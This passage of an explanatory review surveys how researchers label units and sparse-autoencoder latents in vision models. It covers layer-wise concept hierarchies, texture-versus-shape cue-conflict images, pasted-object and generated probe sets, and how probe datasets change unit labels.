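Colour units fall from 36 in the first convolutional layer (38% of the layer) to 12 in the last (5%), while object units rise from 2 (2%) to 114 (45%). The shares are a better guide than the counts because the layers differ in size. The number of texture units nearly quadruples by layer 4, but the layer size grows by about as much, so their share stays near a fifth for four layers before dropping to 9%.

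People chose these descriptions freely, so the counts don't depend on Broden's list of concepts or on the limit that IoU places on common colours. The counts don't show a neat sequence from textures to parts to objects, since layer 2 has 22 object units and no part units. This may be partly because a person who sees patches of dogs' heads may simply write "dog". Object descriptions are also less reliable in early layers. In a further check, raters accepted 68% of them in layer 2, compared with 90% in layer 5.

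Concepts do not appear during training in the same order as they appear across the layers. Bau and colleagues tested the last layer at many points during training and saw object and part detectors from about 10,000 training steps onwards. They found no sign that units in this layer first detected textures or materials and then switched to objects, though some units changed from one object to another. Zhou and colleagues followed two units that detected roads before they detected cars and airplanes.

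### How the training task changed the mix

In 2017, Bau and colleagues found more unique detectors in networks trained on places than in networks of the same design trained on ImageNet's object names. Object detectors help networks recognise scenes, but Broden's photographs from Places may also have favoured the networks trained on places.

Zhou and colleagues also took a network trained on one dataset and continued its training on the other. When an ImageNet network learned places, a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls, and two other dog units came to match horses and cows. Of the 256 units in the last layer, 139 kept their concept. Among the 117 that changed, the old and new concepts usually shared a visual property: shape for 47 units, texture for 31 and colour for 18. Only 13 moved to a similar type of object. An object label can therefore omit a simpler property that the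 unit also responds to, such as a white, streaky surface.

The 2017 studies also covered self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels. The longer paper tested twelve of them, with tasks such as colouring grey pictures, solving jigsaw puzzles and predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. The detectors varied with the task. The colouring network, which received only grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors, while the sound network had some detectors for people and cars.

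The shortage of object detectors is the more reliable part of this result, because Broden's test for textures is lenient. A network that Zhou and colleagues trained from scratch to help write captions had many object detectors, so networks can develop them without class labels.

### Four vision transformers

Vision transformers provide a better test of whether simple concepts come first, because even their early layers can use the whole image. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled units in all 12 layers of four transformers with the same design but different training:

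- a supervised model, trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet
- CLIP, trained on images with captions
- DINOv2, trained on 142 million images without labels
- MAE (masked autoencoder), trained to fill in hidden parts of images

The researchers used CLIP-Dissect with 113,305 probe images from ImageNet's validation set and Broden, and the usual list of 20,000 common English words. In each layer, they kept only the units that matched their assigned word better than the layer's average, which left about 320 of 768.

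This left 1,450 different words. Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT sorted them into categories, and the researchers checked and adjusted the result. The list has 45 colours, 74 textures and materials, 449 objects and machines, 270 places and buildings, and 254 natural elements and organisms. The rest are activities, abstract words, names and unknown words. Each word has only one category, so a unit labelled "orange" counts as a colour unit even if it responds to the fruit.

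In all four models, colours were the largest category in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers. Objects and organisms were rare in the early layers and dominated the late ones. ResNet-50, a CNN, had much the same profile, but had more textures in its middle layers than the transformers had on average.

A second measurement used image complexity instead of words. A separate network, trained on human ratings, estimated how complex people would find the five images that most activated each unit. Average complexity rose with depth in three of the models. In DINOv2, it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last layer.

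MAE had the most units for textures and materials, which made up almost half of its labelled units in the middle layers. About a quarter of CLIP's labelled units in the late layers matched activities such as "golf" or "cooking", perhaps because captions often mention what people are doing. DINOv2 had more units for places and activities in its middle layers than elsewhere, and a steep rise in object units at the very end.

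Dorszewski and colleagues then trained three of the transformers further, on either 200 species of bird or eight types of blood cell. Both tasks reduced the number of different concepts in the late layers. After training on blood cells, colours and textures became more common, and organisms, objects and activities became rarer. After training on birds, colours became more common, but organisms increased only slightly on average. CLIP accounted for much of that slight increase. DINOv2 hardly changed, yet it still classified the birds most accurately (87%, compared with 80% for CLIP).

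The blood-cell result needs caution because the researchers appear to have used the same everyday probe images after the additional training. If so, a unit for one type of blood cell would get its label from ordinary photographs, and a colour word might be only the closest available match.

### Self-supervised models since 2017

Some later self-supervised models still lean towards simple properties, but others match objects well. MAE is closest to the 2017 pattern. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) measured how well each layer of eleven image encoders preserves a human-like colour structure. Two MAE models had the best match at nearly every depth and were the only encoders whose match did not decline towards the output.

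*Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023) reports that, in linear probes, masked-image models were worse at recognising objects than models such as DINO and MoCo v3, which learn by comparing different views of the same image. DeiT, a supervised transformer, did better still, and also labelled ADE20K's objects more accurately than every self-supervised model tested except iBOT.

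Newer models in the DINO family have many units that respond to groups of objects, although fewer than supervised models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) tested whether single units in DINOv2 and a supervised transformer could distinguish twelve broad groups of ImageNet classes, such as cats, flowers and furniture. It scored each unit by AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. DINOv2 had at least one unit above 0.70 for nine groups, and the supervised model had at least one for eleven. For primates, 30 units in DINOv2 and 107 in the supervised model exceeded 0.70. The comparison favours the supervised model because its training labels included the classes used in the test.

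A count of detectors doesn't show which kinds of concept a model represents unless it is broken down by concept level, such as texture or object. *UniMoCo* (2021) repeated Network Dissection on later self-supervised CNNs and found more detectors in a model trained without labels than in an ordinary supervised one, but this total could include any mixture of textures and objects.

Supervised and self-supervised models also share a preference for texture. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (2020) tested CNNs on images with the shape of one object and the texture of another. Most self-supervised models usually classified these images by texture, as supervised models do. SimCLR, the self-supervised model least biased toward texture, did so in 58–61% of cases, about the same as the supervised Inception-V3.

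### Sparse autoencoders on densely labelled images

SAE latents may show what each layer encodes more clearly than single units do. In the November 2025 tests of DINOv3 on ADE20K, Beattie and colleagues got the best results by combining two types of SAE. With this combination, 57.6% of the 151 classes had a matching latent in the final layer, meaning one with an average precision of at least 0.3.

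They also compared layers in the second half of the model, using a type of SAE that did slightly less well:

| Layer of 24 | Classes with a matching latent | Mean average precision | Active latents per patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 7.9% | 0.08 | 91 |
| 16 | 15.2% | 0.12 | 92 |
| 18 | 9.9% | 0.09 | 12 |
| 20 | 17.9% | 0.15 | 22 |
| 22 | 38.4% | 0.27 | 35 |
| 24 | 45.0% | 0.32 | 7 |

(For the final layer, the paper's main comparison gives 40.5% for what appears to be the same SAE. No whole number of classes out of 151 gives that share, so two digits are probably swapped.)

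The match with objects and stuff improves greatly in the last few layers. The dip at layer 18 may occur because its SAE has far fewer active latents than the one at layer 16. The match also improves towards the end of two smaller versions of DINOv3. But ADE20K's classes don't include colours or textures, so these numbers can't show whether simple concepts become rarer.

Beattie and colleagues also looked for latents that distinguish butterfly subspecies with nearly identical wings. Latents from layer 22 separated the subspecies better than those from layer 24, the last layer. The best latents matched known differences, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch. In photographs of fish, the SAE found common body parts, which cover many patches, more reliably than rare ones.

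In the same study, DINOv3 did much better than Perception Encoder, a model trained on images and text. Only 9.2% of ADE20K's classes had a matching latent for Perception Encoder. Beattie and colleagues suggest that self-supervised training produces activations that an SAE can separate more easily. The choice of layer could also explain the difference. Perception Encoder's developers report that its best representations are not in the last layer, so the test may have missed them if the SAE used that layer.

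#### One concept split across several latents

An SAE can also make a concept look weaker than it is by splitting it across latents. This splitting causes the gaps that Mencattini and colleagues found in activation maps for grass and ceilings. In the same October 2026 study, they compared the F1 score of the best single DINOv2 latent for each ADE20K class with that of a linear probe. With a standard TopK SAE, the best latent scored on average 57.5% as high as the probe, so it lacked much of the information the probe could use.

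A modified SAE encourages neighbouring patches to share latents, which it splits into two groups. The first group represents a patch using only its neighbours, and the second represents whatever is left over. With this SAE, the best latent reached 65.4% of the probe's score, and a measure of how consistently latents follow the labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

This kind of splitting affects large regions more than parts that fit inside one patch, such as a door handle, which can't be divided between neighbours. A lawn that covers 50 patches can be divided among many latents, so a count of matching latents may understate how well a layer encodes large regions.

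#### Separate latents for parts and whole images

In November 2026, Benou and Riklin Raviv trained two SAEs on CLIP. The local SAE has 8,192 latents for patch tokens from the second-to-last layer, and the global SAE has 2,048 latents for the final representation of the whole image. A table of weights, called the "bridge", predicts each global latent from a few local ones. When the researchers looked for latents that matched PartImageNet's labels, they chose local latents for parts and global latents for groups of objects.

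Parts and whole objects therefore both have matching latents near the end of the model. What a latent encodes depends on both the layer's depth and the token it comes from. A researcher who tested only class tokens could wrongly conclude that late layers no longer encode parts.

The bridge, a trained method, recovered about 89% of the correct links between objects and their parts. Most of its advantage over co-occurrence came from a final training stage that adjusts the local latents to fit the bridge. Without that stage, it recovered only 67.5% of the links. Because the higher figure depends on adjusting the latents, it is stronger evidence that training can make them fit this structure than that CLIP itself organises parts this way.

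On PartImageNet, the local latents scored 49.1 for how well their active areas matched the masks, compared with 44.3 for the best earlier method. On COCO-Stuff, the scores were 50.7 and 44.5.

### Checking the simple-to-complex hierarchy

Vocabulary can exaggerate how much more varied late layers are than early ones. Network Dissection counts the different concepts that a layer's units match, and Broden has 11 colours but 584 object classes. The 36 colour units in AlexNet's first layer could therefore add at most 11 to the count, while the 114 object units in its last layer could add up to 114. Similarly, Dorszewski and colleagues found about twice as many different words in late layers as in early ones, and 19 units in the supervised model's first layer had the label "green".

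This ceiling does not affect the share of units in each category. Only 45 of the 1,450 words are colours, so their number on the list would not make colours dominate the first layer.

Stronger evidence comes from annotators who could describe latents in their own words. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trained SAEs on the layers of a supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers annotated 200 latents per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, using pictures that showed both the whole image and the most active patch. They again found colours and lines in early layers and more objects in later ones, so a fixed vocabulary can't fully explain this order. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) describes the same order at six depths of a larger CLIP model, with scenes in the deepest layers, but supports it with examples instead of counts.

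The annotations also revealed concepts that fall outside the usual levels and have no labels in Broden. One latent in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fits within a single patch. Others respond to curves at a particular angle or to a particular position in the image.

The middle layers were the hardest to interpret. Some of their latents seemed to encode the space between two objects, or the vanishing point of a view. If few units in a middle layer match any label, the dataset may lack labels for the concepts that layer's units encode.

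Scoring can also hide concepts. For *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the class token in each of the 40 layers of a large DINOv2. They looked for latents active on a complete group of related ImageNet classes, such as all the whales or all the woodwind instruments. Across all layers, 479 latents covered more than 99% of such a group, while only six random directions and none of the model's own units did. Later layers had more of these latents.

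This supports the idea that broad groups of objects appear late, but it is a poor test of the early layers. The class token starts out the same for every image and gathers information only through attention, so an early layer could encode a lot in its patch tokens while its class token contained very little.

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) tested what a vision-language model could read from each layer of its image encoder. Words for attributes such as colour became more common from layer 5, peaked around layer 15 and then dropped sharply. Object recognition stayed at or below chance until about layer 12. However, the researchers read every layer through a component trained on the last one, so an early layer could score badly just because its format was unfamiliar. They argue that each layer adds to the output of the layers before it, so the component has already learned to handle early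 output. If so, the last layer could still contain information about colour even though colour words are rare there.

Simple concepts remain in some late layers. *FaCT* (2025), which traces a classifier's decisions back to concepts, found "red surface" and "baby faces" in a late layer of a CNN, and "bright yellow" in a vision transformer. Together with the MAE results, this suggests that deeper layers add complex concepts without always removing simple ones.

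An SAE can show the same hierarchy without learning from any photographs. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) trained SAEs on a CLIP model's activations for random noise. Latents from early layers matched repeating patterns, and those from later layers matched dogs' ears, fingers and odometers. The hierarchy probably comes from CLIP, whose late layers group photographs by content, so even directions learned from noise pick out similar photographs. A meaningful-looking latent in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has found a concept the model uses. Almost no random directions passed the stricter test by Olson and colleagues, so passing it is better evidence that a latent is special.

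The trend also does not always continue when a language model processes the image. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) followed image tokens through the language-model layers of three vision-language models and measured the share of directions that respond selectively to objects. The share fell from the early to the middle layers in all three. It rose again in Gemma and LLaVA but stayed low in Qwen, where more directions encoded position instead. According to the paper, information about objects may be spread over many directions, so a lower share does not mean the model has lost it.

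## Images built to separate texture, object and scene

Cats and fur usually appear together in photographs, as do bedrooms and beds. If every cat in a probe dataset has fur, a unit that encodes fur and a unit that encodes cats will both match "cat", and adding more such photographs won't separate them. Masks help little because the fur covers nearly the same pixels as the cat.

Researchers can separate texture, object and scene by making images in which these don't match as they usually do, such as a cat without fur or a dog in a bamboo forest. They can mix two photographs, paste cut-outs or use an image generator. These methods give more control over an image's content, but the results look less like the photographs that most models were trained on.

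### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known set of such images comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They collected 160 pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, car and bottle, and 48 texture images, three per class. The animal textures were typically close-ups of skin or fur. Bottles have no such texture, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. They kept only images that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

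They then combined the two kinds of image by style transfer. This method adjusts the pixels of a new image until a CNN's activations at each position resemble those for the cat, and the correlations between its units, calculated over the whole image, resemble those for elephant skin. The result has a cat's outline and an elephant's grey, wrinkled surface. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9% for this picture, and none of its top three answers was a cat.

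With 16 shapes, 16 textures and five images for each pairing, the set has 1,280 images. In 80 of them the shape and texture come from the same class, which leaves 1,200 with a conflict. The score is the share of shape answers among the answers that name either the shape or the texture:

shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

Suppose a model names the shape in 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture in 560, and something else in 400. Its shape bias is 240/(240 + 560), or 30%. A model that names the shape in 60 images and the texture in 140 also scores 30%, although it names neither in the other 1,000. Shape bias should therefore be reported with the share of images in which the model names either the shape or the texture.

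In a 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, people had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs restyled to look like randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer helped to predict the class. This network had a shape bias of 81%. The preference for texture therefore came largely from the training images, not the network's design.

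These scores describe a model's answers, but the same images could also be used to test a unit. For cats, 75 images have a cat's shape and another class's texture, and 75 have a cat's texture and another class's shape. A unit that encodes cat shape should be more active on the first group, and a unit that encodes fur should be more active on the second.

### Re-tests of the texture bias

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) describes these images as the de facto standard for this kind of test, but shows examples in which style transfer did not separate shape from texture cleanly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found the same flaw and two others. The texture also fills the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. People answered by clicking icons showing object outlines, which may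 have nudged them towards shape. The icons probably do not fully explain people's shape bias, because it was still substantial when Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore shape.

Burgert and colleagues degraded one property at a time in 800 ordinary photographs. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely preserves edges, and colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from class names instead of icons. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and models kept.

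| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer CNN | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

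They conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape rather than texture, and that modern training greatly reduces this reliance. Of the models tested, CLIP was most similar to people.

Comparisons within a column are more reliable than comparisons between columns because the changes differ in strength. Burgert and colleagues found that shuffling a 6 by 6 grid reduced shape information to 18% of its original level, while a nearly identical version of the smoothing filter reduced texture only to 52%. This difference in strength may explain some of the gap between 27.6% and 79.5%. Shuffling also adds straight edges where the pieces meet.

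The two studies also define shape and texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape, while Burgert and colleagues count the contours of parts as local shape. A network that recognises cats from small patches of fur, ears and eyes would be biased towards texture by the first definition and reliant on local shape by the second. The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because both sets of results fit an older ResNet-50 that depends much more on small patterns than on their arrangement.

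The 2018 scores should not be applied to current models. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) notes that vision-language models are more shape-biased than the image encoders inside them, and that prompt wording shifts the bias. A score for the whole model therefore does not describe what its encoder represents. Researchers still use the original 16-class test. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, applies it to nine versions of ResNet-34.

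Reliance on texture also depends on what the images show. Burgert and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 design on different kinds of image. Smoothing texture hurt networks trained on aerial and satellite pictures most, because fields and residential areas look like textures in these pictures. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

### Objects pasted onto scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) separates objects from scenes by pasting objects cut out of COCO photographs onto pictures of places. The dataset has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten objects, such as a dog or a backpack, with ten scenes, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Yang and Kim first removed scene pictures that already contained one of the ten objects, then scaled each object to between a third and a half of the scene image and pasted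 it at a random location.

They trained one ResNet-50 to name the objects and another to name the scenes, using the same 100,000 images (less a tenth for testing). They then removed the objects or replaced the scenes with grey to check what each network needed:

| Network trained to name | Accuracy on full images | Without the object | Without the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 91.1% | 9.7% | 93.1% |
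| Scenes | 94.0% | 95.5% | 9.8% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, so each network needed only the part of the picture it was trained to name. Yang and Kim also varied how much the dog mattered to a scene network by changing how many scenes included dogs in training. When dogs appeared in every bamboo forest picture and in no other scene, removing the dog lowered the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs in training, removing the dog lowered it only from 95% to 93%.

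They knew how much each feature mattered, so they could check whether methods for explaining a model gave the right answer. Concept vectors did best at showing that objects matter more to the object network than to the scene network, and they tracked the dog's changing importance most closely. Some other methods did much worse. Guided backpropagation, which highlights the pixels that supposedly influenced the model's answer, outlined the dog almost as clearly when it mattered little as when it mattered a lot.

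The benchmark shows only what a network uses: the scene network does not need dogs, but its activations may still contain information about them.

The images are also useful for testing units. Each object appears equally often in every scene, so a unit that encodes only dogs has a balanced accuracy of 50% for "bedroom", unlike the bed unit in the earlier example.

### Collages for testing SAE latents

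*Archetypal SAE* (2025) applies a similar approach to SAEs, using images that contain several known objects and no natural scene. It describes twelve datasets of 2,000 collages. Each collage contains four different objects, such as types of gem, chosen from a set of 9 to 20. The researchers ran the collages through a vision model, averaged the activations over each image, and trained an SAE with exactly as many latents as there were objects in the set. Ideally, each latent would be active when one particular object was present.

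Standard SAEs struggled to recover the objects, although a modified SAE designed to give more stable latents did better. The standard SAEs' difficulty is a warning because this task is easier than most real ones. An object in these collages appears in 20% to 44% of the images, depending on the dataset, while many concepts in photographs are far rarer.

The test is less informative about the SAEs that researchers use in practice, which often have thousands of latents. An SAE with only 9 to 20 latents has no spare ones to split an object across. Klotz and colleagues also object that the collages lack visual richness, which may limit the evaluation of larger SAEs.

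### Birds with one attribute changed

Bird photographs have the same problem with parts and colours. Blue Jays nearly always have blue crowns, so a model can infer the crown's colour from the species. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) contains generated pictures that break this link, such as a Blue Jay with a yellow crown. It has 38,400 images, 50 for each of 768 pairings of a species with a new attribute, and covers 33 species from CUB, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with attributes.

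The images came from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes some of it at each step. A prompt for a Blue Jay with a yellow crown tended to produce an ordinary Blue Jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures from the same noise, one using that prompt and one using a prompt for any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the model's noise predictions for the two pictures. They gradually limited the averaging to the places where the predictions were most similar, then stopped it so that the pictures could develop separately, and kept only the picture of the Blue Jay.

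They generated 500 pictures per pair, and another model selected the 50 it rated most likely to show the new attribute. People then checked samples and removed attributes and pairs that had not worked. In these checks, 98.9% of the labels were correct for the 17 attributes used in the main test. The model's selection may favour pictures in which the attribute is unusually obvious, so models might do worse on less obvious ones.

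Bader and colleagues tested concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then use them to predict the species. One model was 95.9% accurate on the same attributes in CUB's photographs, but it detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of SUB's images and reported the removed attribute in 48.4%. The best model detected 45.7% of the new attributes, while people detected 94.0%.

Bader and colleagues point out that these models did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is not very surprising, because most attributes are absent from any given bird, so a model with a high threshold for reporting an attribute will usually output "no". One model detected only 0.4% of new attributes and never reported a removed one, so it must have output "no" almost every time. The first model often reported removed attributes, which is better evidence that it inferred attributes from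 the species.

CLIP and similar models had to choose one attribute from a group, such as the possible crown colours, or answer "none". The best model chose the new attribute for 46.8% of the images, compared with 9.3% for guessing and 92.4% for people. The six models named the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of their answers.

Klotz and colleagues made the edited pairs described earlier because SUB does not show the same bird before and after a change. They scored an SAE by whether the latents matched to an attribute switched on when the attribute was added and off when it was removed. Suppose they change a breast from solid to spotted in 100 pictures. If the "spotted" latents switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, the net change is 0.35. If the "solid" latents switch off in 30 and on in 10, the net change is −0.20. The score is the first number minus the second, or 0.55. Untrained SAEs scored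 close to zero.

Another set of image pairs comes from COCO photographs. The second image in each pair removes every example of one object, such as all the umbrellas, and keeps the rest of the scene. With CLIP, larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) generally matched COCO's labels better, but beyond a certain size, three of the four SAE types responded less reliably to the removals. When up to three latents could represent an object, how well an SAE matched the labels barely predicted how well it responded to the removals.

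### Generated examples of a concept

Image generators can also supply the example pictures for a concept vector. Astolfi and colleagues compared generated and real pictures for 41 concepts, using 3,860 real images. Besides textures and materials, the concepts included ten from ImageNet, such as "guitarist", and eight from search engines, such as "cast iron". They fitted vectors to the generated and real pictures in late layers of four CNNs, then measured how closely the vectors' directions agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical.

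The average similarity was 0.54 for the generators Flux and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. Similarity varied widely by concept, with scores of 0.70 to 0.82 for "guitarist" and 0.16 to 0.31 for "cast iron". A researcher could not safely replace real pictures of cast iron with these generated ones.

One likely reason is that the generated pictures vary too little. Vectors fitted to two separate groups of generated pictures agreed more closely than vectors fitted to two groups of real ones, whatever the size of the groups. The average CLIP similarity between pictures of the same concept was 0.74 for real pictures and 0.86 to 0.91 for generated ones. Between real and generated pictures it was 0.67 to 0.71, only slightly below the figure for real pictures alone. This suggests that the generated pictures usually showed the right concept but with too little variety.

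Astolfi and colleagues also measured how important each concept was to a related class, such as "striped" to "zebra". Replacing real examples with generated ones raised or lowered this importance by about 0.04 on average. They then used GPT-Image-1 to remove the concept from the class pictures, for example the grass around a golf ball. Importance fell by an average of 0.031 for vectors fitted to real examples, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 for vectors fitted to generated ones. A vector fitted to generated pictures can therefore miss part of a concept's effect.

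As with texture close-ups, the negative examples should come from the same source, or the vector may also encode the generator's style.

### Generating images to test a unit's label

In the tests above, researchers chose the concepts in advance. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, let a language model propose them and then test each proposal on generated images:

1. Rank ImageNet's 1,000 class names by how strongly photographs of each class activate the unit. Take the top five and five random others, and score each on generated pictures.
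2. Show the language model the names and scores, and have it propose a new concept. From "strawberry" and "cherry", it might propose "red fruit".
3. Generate five pictures of the new concept and run them through the model under test.
4. Use the unit's average activation on those pictures as the concept's score, and add it to the list.
5. Repeat the last three steps ten times, then have the language model suggest one broader concept that covers the best three.

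The unit receives the label with the highest score. For one unit, the early labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final label was "weightlifting". On average, the language model supplied the highest-scoring label for 25% of units, so a fixed list of class names would have missed those labels.

The score uses only pictures that match the proposed label, so it cannot detect a label that is too narrow, as the earlier example of cats and dogs showed. For instance, the unit labelled "weightlifting" may also respond to other kinds of exercise. The search can also find only one meaning of a unit that has several, as Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge.

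To test the finished labels, the researchers generated new pictures for each label and measured how well the unit's activation separated them from other images. LINE's average AUC was 0.95, compared with 0.84 for CLIP-Dissect, the next best method. The search and the test used the same generator, which favoured LINE. When the researchers used a different generator for the search, LINE's score fell but remained the highest.

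On a dataset of existing images, each unit's activation correlated only weakly with another model's estimate of how well the unit's label fitted each image. The average correlation was about 0.05, slightly higher than for the other methods. A label can therefore name something that strongly activates a unit but explain very little of the unit's activity on ordinary images.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also edited photographs to remove what a unit's label named. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching unit's activation almost to zero. Sometimes the editor failed to remove the object or left visible flaws, which made it unclear whether an unexpected result came from a wrong label or a bad edit.

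### Control and realism

An unnatural image can change a unit's activation for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised far fewer black silhouettes and line drawings than people did. This could be because the networks relied on texture, or because they had never been trained on such pictures. The researchers made the conflict images partly to avoid this problem, but many of those were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

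The problem is worst when a program designs a picture to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE's pictures with those from DiffExplainer, a method of this kind. DiffExplainer's pictures often activated units more strongly, but they contained visual noise that people could not interpret. A unit may therefore respond most strongly to something that never appears in a photograph.

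Comparing two constructed images is safer than comparing a constructed image with a photograph. In Choi and Lim's albatross test, for example, both sets of pictures had cut-out edges, so the edges alone could not explain the difference between them. If a unit is active on a photograph of a dog in a park but inactive when the dog is pasted into a bedroom, the cause could be the scene, the lighting or the edge of the cut-out. To test this, the researcher can paste the dog into a different park. If the unit is still inactive, the change from park to bedroom is probably not the cause.

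Yang and Kim trained their networks on the pasted pictures, so the test images were of a familiar kind. They argue that an explanation method that fails on these simple images will probably fail on harder ones too, but acknowledge that a method that succeeds on them may still give wrong results on real photographs. The argument about failure does not apply to units in a model trained only on photographs, because pasted pictures may be harder for such a model than ordinary scenes. A unit that misses pasted dogs might still detect dogs in ordinary scenes.

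Some photographs naturally separate concepts that usually occur together, and researchers can use them to confirm results from constructed images. If a unit responds to a cat's shape but not its fur in the conflict images, it should also respond to a hairless cat but not to a fur coat.

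## How the choice of probe images changes the result

Testing the same unit with the same method can produce different labels if the photographs differ. In 2022, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured this effect on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 to name scenes. They tested the model separately with two subsets of Broden: 19,733 photographs from ADE20K, and the 10,103 PASCAL photographs that have masks for objects and parts.

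They compared the 123 units in the layer before the final classifier whose best label passed the 0.04 IoU cut-off on both sets. The main text of the paper reports very different labels for 60 of these units, while the appendix lists 69 by number. Six of the 123 units are shown here:

| Unit | Label from ADE20K | IoU | Label from PASCAL | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
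| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | horse | 0.153 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | television | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues counted the labels of the first two units as similar. Seven of the 123 units were labelled "pool table" on ADE20K, but on PASCAL the same seven units matched airplane, ceiling, horse, food, bird, motorbike and television. If units this different can all be labelled "pool table", we learn little about any of them from that label.

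Explanations of the classifier's answers changed too. The researchers fitted a simple linear model that predicted each answer from the labelled contents of the picture. When the probe images came from ADE20K, the most important concepts for hockey arenas were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With PASCAL, they were plaything and road, and the explanation for cornfields included "dog".

### Why the labels changed

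Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemantic units did not explain why the labels differed between the datasets. A polysemantic unit, such as one that responds to both pool tables and horses, would get whichever label suited the photographs. The researchers scored each of the 69 units for both of its labels on both datasets, and only seven passed 0.04 for both labels on the same photographs.

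That check is weaker than it looks, because the two datasets use different names for some objects. For 25 of the 69 units, the PASCAL label was "bus", "train", "airplane" or "tvmonitor", and all 25 scored exactly 0 for that label on ADE20K. ADE20K includes such objects, but the same appendix lists them under names such as "autobus", "railroad train" and "plane". The zeros probably mean that no ADE20K mask had the PASCAL name, so more than seven units may respond to both of their concepts.

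Another possible cause is a difference in base rates, the share of images that contain each concept. Dogs appear in 12.0% of the PASCAL images but 0.5% of the ADE20K images. This difference can change a unit's label because Network Dissection uses the probe images to set each unit's activation threshold so that the unit is active at 0.5% of positions.

Suppose a unit responds most strongly to dogs and a little less strongly to sofas, and dogs fill a fifth of each picture they appear in. Dogs then cover 2.4% of the pixels in PASCAL and can take up the unit's whole active region, which is 0.5% of the pixels. This gives an IoU of 0.5/2.4, or 0.21, for "dog". In ADE20K, dogs cover only 0.1% of the pixels, so the other 0.4% of the active region must be elsewhere. If that 0.4% is all on sofas, and sofas cover 1.5% of the pixels, the IoU is 0.20 for "dog" and 0.25 for "sofa". The unit's label changes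 from "dog" to "sofa" although its response to each has stayed the same.

The same concept can also look different in the two collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that PASCAL's "bedroom" pictures tended to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20K's showed whole bedrooms. (PASCAL has no scene labels, so its "bedroom" pictures were presumably the ones the classifier called bedrooms.) Only PASCAL's pictures of tree farms contained people.

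These causes are hard to separate, as unit 185 shows. Its IoU with "chair" was 0.077 on ADE20K but 0.011 on PASCAL. A shortage of chairs can't explain the drop, because they appear in 13.5% of PASCAL images, compared with 16.7% of ADE20K images. PASCAL's chairs may look different, or its horses may have raised the threshold so far that the unit's responses to chairs fell below it. Rescoring the PASCAL chairs with the ADE20K threshold would help distinguish these two explanations.

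To test the effect of base rates in general, a researcher could draw a subset of each dataset in which every concept is equally common, and count how many labels still differ. Synthetic images allow a cleaner test. Nicolson and colleagues released their shapes and textures as a dataset called Elements, which researchers could use to build probe sets that vary how often a concept appears without changing how it looks, or the reverse.

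### Base rates and the reliability of scores

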